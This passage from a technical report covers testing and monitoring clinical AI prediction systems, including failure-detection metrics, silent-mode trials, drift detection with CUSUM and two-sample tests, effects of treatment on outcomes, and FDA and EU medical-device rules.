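Number formats can also affect the results. On one dataset, Jaeger and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.95 for separating right answers from wrong ones with 64-bit numbers, but only 0.86 with 32-bit numbers, because rounding turned many high probabilities into exactly 1. The test should therefore use the same number format as the hospital's server.

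Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that AURC gives too much weight to the most confident errors. Among 1,000 ranked predictions, an error in first place adds 3.2 times as much to AURC as an error in 100th place, although a monitor that withholds the bottom 100 lets both through. Their alternative divides the errors among accepted cases by the number of all cases, not just accepted ones. In the worked example, this gives 50/1,000, or 5%. Averaging this rate over the thresholds gives the two errors nearly equal weight. The new metric changed the ranking of methods on five of six datasets. For a ward that will use one fixed threshold, the counts at that threshold are more informative than either average.

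### What synthetic faults leave out

Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023), in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, compared synthetic damage, including blur, noise and changes in brightness, with real differences between patients and sites. The table gives the AURC of maximum softmax probability for three of their four types of image.

| Images | Familiar | Synthetic damage | Other sites or datasets | Unseen subtypes |
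|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 15.3% | 18.6% | 23.1% | Not tested |
| Skin lesions | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.8% | 49.3% |
| Lung nodules | 6.7% | 8.2% | Not tested | 12.1% |

A team that tested only on skin images with synthetic damage would have expected an average error rate below 1%, but the rate was 49.3% on lesion types missing from the training data. Even the best of the study's nine methods had an area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) of 45.5% on those lesions.

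A monitor's results on one change in the data may not carry over to a similar change. One method outperformed all the others on skin images from one clinic but fell behind on images from another. On chest X-rays, Monte Carlo dropout helped when Bungert and colleagues brightened the images but did harm when they darkened them. The hospital should therefore test the monitor on changes in both directions and on data from more than one other hospital.

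Teams also tend to add synthetic faults to patient records at random. On the ward, blurred X-rays are more common among breathless patients who cannot hold still, so blur occurs more often in high-risk patients. To reproduce this, the team can blur a larger share of breathless patients' X-rays.

The team can also test the monitor on past mix-ups by replaying each one as it stood before staff corrected it. At the assumed rate, the radiology archive should contain about 36 a year, provided staff noticed and corrected them all. If a monitor catches 250 of 300 artificial swaps but only 18 of 36 real ones, the real result deserves more weight, despite the smaller sample.

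### How many failures are enough

A monitor that catches all 300 wrong X-rays in a test may still miss some in use. If its true miss rate were 1%, it would have a 4.9% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of catching all 300, assuming the cases are independent. The 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate is therefore about 1%. For n cases without a miss, this limit is roughly 3/n. A single miss in 300 raises it to 1.6%.

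Pooling different failures can hide this uncertainty. A set of 300 test cases might contain 30 cases of each of ten failure types. A monitor that misses none of the 30 wrong X-rays could still miss up to 9.5% of wrong X-rays in future cases. The 1% limit applies only to the overall miss rate for that mixture of failures.

The 300 cases also have to be relevant and independent. In the earlier swap test, 400 of 1,000 swaps lowered the score to 15% or less, so the team would need about 750 swaps to produce 300 relevant failures. As with the reference set, the cases need to come from many patients, because repeated scores from the same few patients are not independent.

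### Rejection and miss rates by patient group

A low overall false-alarm rate can hide a high rate in a small group. Suppose the model makes 1,000 correct predictions, 900 for patients well represented in the training data and 100 for patients from a small minority. If the monitor flags 27 of the 900 (3%) and 23 of the 100 (23%), the overall rate is 5%, but nearly a quarter of the minority patients lose a correct prediction.

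Zadorozhny and colleagues warn that a detector may treat patients with a rare outcome as unfamiliar even though they belong in the data. They consider a separate detector for each outcome impractical, because the hospital would have to know the outcome before choosing which detector to use. COMPOSER avoids this problem by comparing each case with both of its conformal sets.

A higher rejection rate for one patient group is not always unfair. Predictions can be less accurate for OOD patients, as Azizmalayeri found, and withholding a wrong score may protect a patient. For each group, the team should report the share of all predictions withheld, the share of correct predictions withheld and the share of wrong predictions the monitor missed. If most of the scores withheld from a group are correct, the hospital can add more patients from that group to the data used to fit the monitor. Loosening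 the threshold for that group would also restore scores but let more errors through.

Small groups also have few errors to count. If 8 of the 100 minority patients have wrong predictions and the monitor catches all 8, its miss rate in that group could still be as high as 31%. Injecting faults into these patients' records adds test cases, but several altered versions of one patient's record should not count as separate patients.

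### Silent mode

In silent mode, the complete system runs on live data and stores its scores and alarms without showing them to clinicians. *The silent trial* reports that a model for detecting obstructed kidneys in infants had an AUROC of 0.90 before its silent trial but only 0.50, no better than chance, during it. The developers found changes in the infants' ages, the side of the obstruction and the image format. After they corrected these problems, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two independent silent datasets.

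Performance fell less in other trials. *From prediction to practice* reports a 13-month silent trial of a model that predicted which patients would miss MRI appointments. Its AUROC was 0.61 on 5,882 appointments, compared with 0.65 in validation. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* reports a three-month silent trial on 884 clinical notes, in which the system also performed worse than it had on past records. These trials tested prediction models, so they support silent testing of a separate monitor only by analogy.

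In silent mode, the team can count the monitors' daily alarms, track late or missing data, and check whether each alarm would have arrived before the score. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* also recommends counting how often patients fall outside the group a model supports. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, add choosing risk thresholds and checking fairness locally. The team can also insert faults into copies of live records and run them through the system, since nobody on the ward will see the results.

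*A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* points out that the length of the trial depends on how common the outcome is and how far ahead the model predicts. A week is enough for a first estimate of the number of alarms per day. If two monitored patients deteriorate each day, recording 300 deteriorations takes about five months. These outcomes are especially useful because no treatment prompted by the scores has altered them.

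Chest X-ray software in the NHS went through a similar stage. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* reports that the results informed the software's settings and safety documentation. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* states that there is no standard procedure for silent evaluation, so the hospital should write down its measures and pass marks before it starts. The hospital also needs a rule for telling the ward when a silent alarm reveals a real mix-up, because leaving a wrong X-ray in a patient's record could cause harm.

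Silent mode cannot show whether nurses would notice an alarm, respond in time or trust the remaining scores too much. *TRIAGE* lists alert fatigue, extra workload and automation bias among the harms to look for when staff use a system. Patient benefit depends on the whole workflow, and *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* recommends testing this with a randomised comparison where feasible.

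### Acceptance criteria

A reviewer needs pass marks that the team set before seeing the results. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* calls for documented stress tests before a system influences care, such as tests on images with severe metal artefacts. The pass marks below are invented for the hospital's system.

| What the reviewer checks | Pass mark |
|---|---|
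| Test conditions | Software versions and thresholds stay fixed, and no test patient contributed to training, fitting or thresholds |
| Stopped data feeds | No misses in 300 simulated stoppages |
| Wrong X-rays | At least 252 caught out of 300 that move the score across 15% |
| Held-out disease, scanner, hospital and period | In each test, the monitor catches more errors than random flagging would, by a margin too large for chance |
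| Real incidents | The team has replayed every known mix-up from the past year and explained each miss |
| False alarms in silent mode | At most 1% of sound predictions, and no more than 24 bedside assessments a day |
| Patient groups | No group loses correct scores at more than twice the overall rate, and each miss rate comes with its upper limit |
| Timing in silent mode | At least 99.9% of alarms arrive before the score would appear |

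The pass mark of 252 is based on the hazard analysis's assumption that the monitor catches 80% of wrong X-rays. If the true rate were exactly 80%, the monitor would have just under a 5% chance of catching 252 or more out of 300. The check on ten pairs of numbers, which caught 57% of random swaps in the earlier calculation, might well fail this test. If it did, the manufacturer could improve the check, or keep it and recalculate the risk with the lower catch rate.

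If the team changes a monitor after a failed test, it has to repeat the test on new patients. A monitor that passes only after the team has repeatedly adjusted it to the same 300 cases may do no better on new patients than it did before the changes.

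## Detecting gradual change across many patients

A monitor that passes these tests can still miss a change that affects every patient slightly. In the earlier example, a recalibrated analyser raises every creatinine result by 5%. If the logarithms of the results have a standard deviation of 0.5, that is a shift of about 0.1 standard deviations. A monitor that used to flag the highest 1% of results would now flag 1.3%. With results from 100 patients a day, the average number of alarms per day would rise from 1 to 1.3, an increase too small to notice.

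The daily average is much more sensitive. If the 100 patients are independent, their average varies a tenth as much as a single result (1/√100), so the same rise increases the average by one of its own standard deviations. The average is at least that high on about one ordinary day in six, so one high average is weak evidence of a change, but a recalibrated analyser gives high averages day after day.

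### Comparing recent patients with earlier ones

A two-sample test compares data from a reference period with data from a recent window and estimates how surprising the difference would be if both came from the same distribution. For continuous values, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. If 60% of reference results and 52% of recent ones are below 90 µmol/L, the gap at that value is 8 percentage points. For categories, such as the make of X-ray machine, a chi-squared test compares the recent counts with those expected if the distribution had not changed.

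The 5% rise in creatinine produces a true gap of about 4 points. With 10,000 reference results and a 5% false-alarm rate, the test would need a measured gap of 14 points to raise an alarm from one day's 100 results, but only 2.9 points from four weeks' results. It would therefore usually miss the rise on any one day and detect it over four weeks.

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how to turn any measure of distance between two datasets into a test of whether they differ. The software pools the data, shuffles them into two groups of the original sizes and recalculates the distance, perhaps 1,000 times. If 12 of those 1,000 distances are at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 1.2%. The test works for embeddings as well as single values. On the ward, the software should keep each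 patient's hourly scores together when it shuffles.

When samples are large, even a small change can produce a small p-value. With 100,000 results in each set, a test comparing the averages would more often than not detect a creatinine rise of 0.5%, which has no clinical importance. The team should also look at the size of the change.

### Adding up small daily deviations

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up deviations from one day to the next:

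S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k)

Here x(t) is the value for day t, standardised so that ordinary days have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Subtracting the allowance k each day keeps ordinary variation from building up, and the sum S never falls below zero. The chart raises an alarm when S reaches a limit h. The example below uses k = 0.5 and h = 4.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
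|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 1.8 | −0.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| S | 0 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 4.3 |

None of these days is unusual by itself, since a value of 1.8 or more occurs by chance about once in 28 days. But the seven values average 1.1, and the chart raises an alarm on day 7.

Siegmund's approximation, a standard formula for CUSUM charts, gives the average time to an alarm. The table compares the CUSUM with a simpler chart that raises an alarm when one day's value exceeds a fixed limit. With a limit of 2.75, the simpler chart has the same average time between false alarms as the CUSUM.

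| True shift in the daily value | CUSUM | Limit on each day |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 338 days | 338 days |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 27 days | 82 days |
| 1 standard deviation | 8 days | 25 days |
| 3 standard deviations | 2 days | 1.7 days |

The CUSUM detects small shifts much faster and large ones about as fast. These figures cover only rises. Adding a second sum to detect falls would reduce the time between false alarms to about 169 days. Charting all 30 table columns in both directions would produce a false alarm about every six days, and charting all 670 numbers would produce about four a day. Charting a few summaries, such as the average OOD score for each modality and the average predicted risk, is more manageable.

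The false-alarm rate also depends on how accurately the team estimates the ordinary mean. An estimate from 60 days of data will typically be off by 0.13 standard deviations, and an error of that size in the wrong direction cuts the time between false alarms from 338 days to about 150. The formula also assumes that successive days are independent, but many patients stay for several days, and weekends differ from weekdays. The hospital can reduce both problems by counting each patient once, on admission, and comparing each day only with the same day of the week.

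### A control chart for unfamiliar images

Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues, most of whom worked at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), compared the two kinds of chart on medical images in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (2024). They used a network to extract features from each image and measured how closely these resembled the average features of familiar images. They simulated 60 days with 100 images a day. Up to 1% of the images were unfamiliar during the first 30 days, and the share rose on day 31.

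| Unfamiliar images | Share after day 31 | Daily average outside three standard deviations | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT slices from the wrong angle | 3–5% | One alarm on day 37, then back within limits | Alarm after 2 to 4 days |
| Images other than chest X-rays | 2–4% (3–5% in the abstract) | No alarm | Alarm after 1 or 2 days |

The CUSUM delay depended on k, which the team varied from 0.10 to 0.75. None of these charts raised a false alarm before the shift, but that period lasted only 30 days. A chart that averaged one false alarm every 30 days would have a 37% chance of raising none in that time.

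The changes were also large. The images other than chest X-rays included ultrasound and MRI scans, which a file header check should stop. For the CT task, the network had learned from labelled examples of both correct and wrong angles. With features from an autoencoder trained without those labels, the monitor detected only 1.4% of the wrong-angle slices.

A subtler test mixed children's chest X-rays into a stream of adult ones. The CUSUM detected the change quickly but raised several false alarms beforehand. The three-standard-deviation rule, applied to single images, caught 89.4% of the children's X-rays and wrongly flagged 10.9% of the adult ones. At 100 images a day, it would raise about 10 false alarms alongside three to five correct ones, which is a good reason to watch the daily total instead.

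### Combining metadata, embeddings and outputs

*CheXstray* (Soin, Merkow and colleagues, 2022) combines many comparisons into one number. For each chest X-ray, the system uses the file header, the primary model's predicted probabilities and an embedding from a separate autoencoder. It compares continuous values with KS tests and categories with chi-squared tests. The researchers found p-values too noisy to track, so the system tracks the test statistics, which measure the size of each difference.

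*Monitoring AI solutions in healthcare* (Lungren, Tarapov and colleagues, 2022), a company blog post by some of the developers, explains how the system combines the statistics. Each day it compares the past 30 days with a reference set. To learn how much each statistic normally varies, it also compares windows from within the reference set with the whole set. It then gives more weight to statistics that changed along with the model's performance during the reference period, when the right answers were known. Suppose the difference in age is 3 standard deviations above normal with a weight of 0.1, the difference in outputs is 2 with a weight of 0.6, and the difference in embeddings is 1 with a weight of 0.3. The combined drift is then 0.3 + 1.2 + 0.3 = 1.8.

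The developers tested the system on PadChest, a Spanish collection of more than 160,000 X-rays that kept its real examination dates. They fitted and validated a model on images up to the end of 2013, then replayed 2014 with artificial changes. They kept only difficult cases in one experiment, replaced frontal views with side views in another, and added children's X-rays without header information in a third. The combined measure showed more drift as the model's performance fell, even without the header.

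These results are encouraging, but the experiments made detection easier than it would be in a hospital. To select difficult cases, the developers kept healthy patients with high scores and ill patients with low ones, which changes the distribution of scores that the monitor uses. The weights also depend on how performance correlated with each statistic during the reference period. If performance hardly varied then, those correlations are mostly noise. In PadChest, radiologists began to take over the labelling from text-analysis software in early 2014, so some of the change in measured performance could come from the labels.

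### Monitoring two commercial products in the NHS

A hospital can monitor a purchased model without sending patient data elsewhere. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tested a platform that processes X-rays inside each hospital and shares only summary results, in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*. They ran two commercial chest X-ray products on past images from two NHS trusts, 898 from one and 564 from the other. Some of the researchers worked for Newton's Tree, the company that makes the platform.

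FAMOS monitors the images, the products' findings and how often readers agree with those findings. For the images, it reduces each image's embedding to 27 numbers and calculates Hotelling's T², which for single images is equivalent to a squared Mahalanobis distance. It flagged 78 of the 898 images. The paper attributes 90% of these to real problems such as poor positioning, although its breakdown counts only 66 images. The number flagged is not evidence of drift, because the researchers built the threshold from the 90th percentile of the same images' scores, and a threshold built this way would flag close to 10% of any collection.

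FAMOS monitors the findings with a CUSUM chart adjusted for each patient's age and sex. Suppose a patient of a given age and sex has a 10% chance of a positive finding, and the chart is designed to detect a doubling of the odds. By the usual formula, a positive finding adds log(2/1.1) = 0.60 to the sum, and a negative one subtracts log(1.1) = 0.10. The sum tends to drift down at a rate of 10%, but if the rate rises enough, it tends to climb. A second chart is designed to detect a halving of the odds. The researchers set the limits by simulation so that each chart had about a 5% chance of a false alarm.

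The charts raised four alarms, three for one product and one for the other. Neither vendor had updated its product, and the researchers did not correct for the number of charts. If each product reported 20 findings, there would be 80 charts, and four false alarms would be expected by chance. The study shows that the platform can run in a hospital but gives little evidence that it can detect real drift.

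Four readers at each trust also accepted or rejected the products' results over ten sessions. The acceptance rate stayed steady at the first trust. At the second, the odds of acceptance rose by about 8% per session, which corresponds to the acceptance rate rising from roughly 70% to 83% over the study. Growing automation bias could explain this, but so could readers learning when the products are reliable. Luis and colleagues point out that they cannot tell these explanations apart without knowing the right answers.

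The platform deleted its raw monitoring data after 30 days, and the team extracted the second trust's data too late to analyse the images or findings. This practical failure may be the most useful result for other hospitals, because a hospital that looks for changes over a year has to keep its data for longer than a year.

### Testing for data change and performance loss separately

Data drift does not prove that the model has got worse. Dolin and colleagues argue that hospitals should treat the two as separate statistical questions.

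| Question | Assumption to be tested | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Have the data changed? | P₀ = P₁ | The two distributions differ by more than chance would explain |
| Has the model got worse? | M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ | Performance has fallen by more than τ |

P₀ and P₁ are the distributions before and after release, M₀ and M₁ are the values of a performance measure, such as accuracy, before and after release, and τ is the largest drop in performance the hospital will tolerate. A single drift alarm would flag a harmless new X-ray machine as a failure and miss concept shift.

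Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after release. They also propose testing whether errors have shifted between groups of patients. If a model gets better for surgical patients and worse for medical ones, its average accuracy may stay the same.

Performance tests are slow when outcomes are rare. Suppose the invented system detected 80% of deteriorations before release, and the hospital will tolerate a fall to 75%. If the true detection rate drops to 70%, the hospital needs about 480 deteriorations to have an 80% chance of showing that the rate is below 75%. At two deteriorations a day, that takes about eight months. A data test can raise an alarm within days, so it is useful as an early warning. The team should still test performance on a fixed schedule, whether or not the data seem to have changed.

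That schedule should include calibration. Guan and colleagues describe a nine-year study of seven models that predicted acute kidney injury. The models continued to rank patients by risk about as well as before, but their predicted probabilities became less accurate.

Repeated testing raises the chance of a false alarm. A hospital that runs an independent test every week at the 5% level has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95⁵²). Overlapping windows make the results harder to interpret because one unusual day stays in a 30-day window for a month and can trigger a run of alarms. A CUSUM already allows for daily checks because its false-alarm rate is expressed as an average time between false alarms. For many tests at once, Dolin and colleagues point to methods such as SAFFRON, which adjusts the threshold as tests accumulate to limit the expected share of alarms that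 are false.

They prefer two-sample tests to conformal monitoring, partly because hospital data are rarely exchangeable. But their tests assume that cases within each period are independent, and hourly scores from the same patients violate that assumption too.

### Looking for performance loss without outcomes

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, a method designed to raise an alarm only when a change in the data worsens the model's performance. D3M gives the model a final layer that produces a range of plausible outputs for each case. The monitor draws many alternative sets of predictions for a batch, records how often each set disagrees with the model's usual answers, and keeps the highest disagreement rate.

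Plausible versions of the model should disagree more on cases it has not learned to handle. Before release, the developers measure the disagreement rate on many batches of familiar cases to find out how high it normally goes. For a 10% false-alarm rate, a new batch raises an alarm if its disagreement rate reaches the top tenth of those results.

The table shows how often D3M detected changes known to harm the model, with batches of 10, 20 and 50 cases. The figures in brackets are for Detectron, an earlier disagreement method that needs the original training data and further training during use.

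| Data | 10 cases | 20 cases | 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease records from different hospitals | 38% (24%) | 25% (57%) | 69% (82%) |
| Everyday photographs | 40% (37%) | 45% (54%) | 74% (83%) |
| Lymph-node images from different hospitals | 89% (97%) | 93% (100%) | 99% (96%) |

D3M worked well on the lymph-node images. On the heart records, its detection rate varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of 19 to 33 percentage points. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that small batches give noisy results. The 10% false-alarm rate would also be too high for daily use, at about one false alarm every ten days.

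Another test of D3M used hospital records and a model that predicts death within 14 days. When trained on patients from before 2018, the model performed almost as well on later patients, and D3M raised few alarms. When trained on adults aged 18 to 52, the model performed worse once patients of other ages were added, and D3M detected the change. D3M responded correctly in both cases, although the age change was artificial.

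Like any monitor that reads only the inputs, D3M cannot detect concept shift. It also needs a special final layer, which a hospital cannot add to a vendor's closed model.

### Late outcomes and successful treatment

Outcomes often become known late, and some become known sooner than others. Suppose a model predicts death within 30 days, and 50 of 1,000 patients will die in that time, 30 of them in the first ten days. If a team checks after ten days and counts everyone still alive as a survivor, it will find a death rate of 3% instead of 5% and may conclude that the model overestimates risk. The team can avoid this error by including only patients whose 30 days have passed. This is easier for the invented system because its outcome is known after 24 hours.

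For outcomes that arrive late, Dolin and colleagues discuss earlier substitutes, such as laboratory results, billing codes, or 30-day readmission instead of 90-day readmission. These substitutes can also drift, for instance when a hospital changes its billing practice. Dolin and colleagues also suggest asking experts to label the cases on which the model is least certain. This helps find errors, but these cases will have more errors than average, so the team also needs a random sample to estimate the overall error rate.

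Treatment causes a harder problem. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 20% risk of deterioration, and 20 of them would deteriorate without extra care. The ward reviews everyone above 15%, and early treatment prevents half of the deteriorations. Ten patients deteriorate, so the model seems to have overestimated their risk by a factor of two. If the developers correct the scores to 10%, similar patients will fall below the 15% limit, their scores will no longer prompt a review, and 20 in 100 will deteriorate.

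The opposite error can also occur. The invented system counts a move to intensive care as deterioration, but a doctor may move a patient partly because the score is high. The score then helps cause the outcome that seems to confirm it.

No calculation on routine data fully removes these effects. The team can compare predictions with outcomes among patients who scored 15% or lower, because those scores did not prompt a review. For patients above the limit, results from silent mode provide a baseline that the alerts did not affect, though it becomes less relevant as practice changes. The team should also record which treatments followed each alert, and should not recalibrate the model just because alerted patients did better than predicted.

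### Sepsis alerts in the first COVID-19 wave

A change can be easy to detect but hard to interpret, as with sepsis alerts in early 2020. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, cited earlier, reports that the daily share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21% as the number of patients fell by 35%. In a hospital with 400 patients, 9% is 36 patients, with a standard deviation of about 6. An increase to 84 patients would trigger a CUSUM alarm on the first day.

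Hospitals had postponed planned operations, so many lower-risk patients were absent, but this can explain less than half of the increase in the share of patients with alerts. If 100 patients become 65 and none of the missing 35 would have had an alert, the share rises from 9/100 to 9/65, or 14%. The rest of the increase must have come from sicker patients or from a change in the readings of those who remained. COVID-19 causes fever, fast breathing and low oxygen, which resemble the signs of bacterial sepsis. It can also cause organ failure that doctors would call sepsis, so some of the extra alerts may have been correct.

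Staff saw the number of patients with an alert rise by about 40% or more during a crisis. The University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis alerts in April 2020. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, attribute the shutdown to spurious alerts caused by changes in the patients during the pandemic. Switching the alerts off reduced the workload but removed a warning for patients who did have bacterial sepsis.

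A hospital in the same position could ask doctors to review 50 randomly chosen alerts. The review would estimate the share of useful alerts to within about 14 percentage points, which is enough to tell a mostly useful system from a mostly useless one. The hospital could then keep the alerts, raise the threshold or return to NEWS2. Raising the threshold until the alert count returns to normal would be risky without this review, because the number of patients who need help may have risen.

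### Resetting the monitors after an update

When a vendor replaces an encoder, the old reference embeddings are no longer valid, even if the predictions stay the same. For example, retraining might reverse the sign of one of two embedding numbers, and the final network might adjust to compensate. Every prediction would be unchanged, but a patient who was at (2, 2) would now be at (2, −2). With the correlation of 0.8 used in the earlier creatinine and urea example, the patient's squared Mahalanobis distance from the old reference data would rise from 4.4 to 40, and the monitor would repeatedly flag familiar types of patients.

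The hospital can build a new reference set from its original patients if it has kept their signals, X-rays and tables. It can run this data through the new encoder and recalculate the means, covariances and thresholds, but it first has to confirm that the vendor did not train the new version on those patients.

| Part of the system | After a new encoder or model version |
|---|---|
| Checks on identity, units and the age of data | Keep, unless the required inputs have changed |
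| OOD scores and p-values | Recalculate from the reference patients' original data |
| Agreement between modalities, and uncertainty estimates | Refit and set new thresholds |
| CUSUM charts of embeddings or predicted risks | Start from zero with a new mean and standard deviation |
| CUSUM charts of raw laboratory values | Keep running |
| Performance baseline | Measure again, overall and in each patient group |

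The team can run both versions side by side for a few weeks, with the new one in silent mode, to establish the new baselines without a gap in monitoring. The team should also repeat the acceptance tests. Guan and colleagues warn that an updated model can lose accuracy on rare conditions or particular groups.

The hospital may not know when the vendor updates the model. Guan and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 answered the same radiology examination questions several months apart and gave different answers 25.5% of the time. Some of that difference could be random, but users of a remotely hosted model cannot easily rule out a change by the vendor. In the invented system, the hourly test cases with known scores would reveal most such changes. The contract should require the vendor to announce updates in advance and include a version number with every score.

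A reset can also hide real drift. If creatinine results rise by 1% a month and the monitor compares each month only with the previous one, it may never raise an alarm, even though results are nearly 13% higher after a year. The hospital should keep one fixed reference period for the raw inputs and replace it only after someone has explained the change and checked that the model still works.

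## Meeting safety standards and medical-device rules

The law requires manufacturers and hospitals to do some of this monitoring, but much of it is only recommended. Guidance explains how a regulator interprets binding laws and regulations, and a manufacturer may comply in another way. A proposal has no effect until a legislature or regulator adopts it. The laws described below do not mention OOD scores or set false-alarm rates, so a manufacturer has to show how its monitors help it meet more general duties.

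### Which decision-support software is a device in the United States

Section 520(o) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is final but non-binding guidance, explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. Software has to meet all four of these criteria:

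1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a measuring device.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

The invented system fails the first criterion because it analyses X-rays and continuous signals. FDA (2026) also lists a very similar product as a device, software that analyses hourly pulse oximetry and heart rate for signs of deterioration and alerts staff. The rules would probably still apply if the X-rays and signals were removed. In another FDA example, software that detects sepsis from patient information and raises an alarm is a device because staff have to act quickly. The guidance treats long-term and short-term predictions differently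 for the same reason. In one example, FDA does not intend to enforce device rules for software that predicts future cardiovascular events, but does intend to enforce them if the same software predicts an event within 24 hours.

The FDA revised the guidance in January 2026. According to Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026?*, the agency largely stopped treating urgency as a reason to fail the third criterion and made it a factor in the fourth. The invented system is a device under both versions.

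For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that software tell users when input values are missing, corrupted or unexpected. The input gate's messages about an old X-ray or a detached lead do this. The recommendation is for software intended to fall outside the device rules, but it is sensible for any system that nurses use under time pressure.

A monitor that the manufacturer supplies with the primary model is part of the device. The regulatory status is less clear when a hospital builds its own monitor for a purchased model. Checking that an image came from a known X-ray machine concerns only the data. Telling a doctor that clear lungs and low oxygen suggest a clot is much closer to diagnosis, so the hospital should ask the FDA before using a monitor that does this.

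### US rules and guidance on monitoring

| Document | Status in November 2026 | Relevance to a runtime monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting rules for device problems | Binding | Logs help establish whether a score contributed to an injury |
| Classification of sepsis software | Binding | Staff must not use the output as the only basis for judging sepsis |
| Classification of one type of imaging software, June 2026 | Binding | Combines a device type with a pre-agreed change plan |
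| Guidance on change plans, August 2025 | Final, non-binding | A manufacturer can agree threshold changes in advance |
| Guidance on the life cycle of AI devices, January 2025 | Draft | Recommends monitoring performance after release |
| Discussion paper on generative AI, August 2026 | Neither guidance nor a formal proposal | Considers relying more on monitoring after release |

The FDA puts sepsis software in class II, under regulation 880.6316. Class II devices must meet special controls, which are requirements for a particular type of device and can include performance standards or surveillance after release. The FDA allows sepsis software to raise alarms about the patient's status but limits it to adjunctive use, meaning it must not be the sole determining factor in assessing sepsis. A runtime monitor has to respect the same limit, so staff still need other information to judge the patient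 when it withholds a score.

This classification would not cover the invented system, which predicts death or intensive care from any cause. Its manufacturer would have to find another device type that fits, or ask FDA to create one.

The life-cycle guidance is the most relevant of these documents to drift. According to *AI as health care*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, it encourages developers to monitor performance after release and identify problems such as drift. It is still a draft from January 2025. An FDA agenda once put its completion on the lower-priority "B-list", but Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that it is now among the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year ending in September 2027. Until it is final, a manufacturer can use the draft for planning but should expect changes.

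References to older guidance also need checking. Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026) reports that on 7 January the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of software. The decision-support guidance of 29 January still lists the 2017 guidance among existing policies.

### The discussion paper on generative AI

The August paper does not directly concern the invented system, because that system produces a number, not text. It would matter for a system such as COMPOSER-LLM, which uses a large language model to read clinical notes. FDA (2026) published the paper on 18 August, and the comment period ended on 19 October. In the introduction, FDA says it is not proposing policy changes or setting out the evidence it will expect from manufacturers.

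Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists shadow deployment, another name for silent mode, among the possible forms of clinical evidence. According to the National Law Review, FDA is considering whether manufacturers should repeat performance tests and review samples of real-world responses. Many products use a general model from another company, which may change it without involving the device manufacturer. The law firm Katten notes that monitoring may therefore have to cover the underlying model too. The hourly test cases in the invented system would help monitor that model, although a generative model may need several runs of each case because its answers vary.

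Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release and rely more on monitoring afterwards. This could bring useful products to patients sooner. But in the earlier example, a hospital needed about eight months of outcomes to show that the detection rate had fallen below 75%. If regulators accept weaker evidence, patients bear the extra risk during those months, and for longer if nobody is monitoring.

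### European Union

The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) already applies to software. It classifies software by the harm a wrong decision could cause, and the hypothetical system would probably fall into class IIb or III, the two highest. The AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI systems, which include medical devices that need an outside body's assessment before sale, but these duties do not yet apply.

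| Provision | Duty | How a runtime monitor can help |
|---|---|---|
| MDR, Articles 83–86 | Collect and analyse data throughout the device's life, and report on them yearly for classes IIb and III | Supplies alarm counts, rejection rates and comparisons of scores with outcomes |
| MDR, Article 87 | Report serious incidents within 15 days, or sooner for deaths and serious public health threats | Records what staff saw and when |
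| MDR, Article 88 | Report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents that could affect the balance of benefit and risk | Detects the rise with a method and limit chosen in advance, such as a CUSUM |
| AI Act, Article 9 | Manage risks throughout the system's life | Controls a named hazard |
| AI Act, Article 12 | Log events automatically | Records alarms, thresholds and withheld scores |
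| AI Act, Article 14 | Allow people to understand, disregard and stop the system | Gives the reason for an alarm and the fallback |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Resist errors, faults and inconsistencies | Rejects bad inputs and starts the fallback |
| AI Act, Article 72 | Monitor performance after release under a documented plan | Supplies the same data as for the MDR |

The manufacturer should count confirmed incidents separately from alarms and apply the Article 88 test to the incidents, because an alarm can mean that the safety measure worked. This happens, for example, when the monitor catches an X-ray from the wrong patient before anyone uses the score. If the monitor misses the X-ray and the woman with pneumonia reaches intensive care late, the manufacturer has to investigate whether the device contributed.

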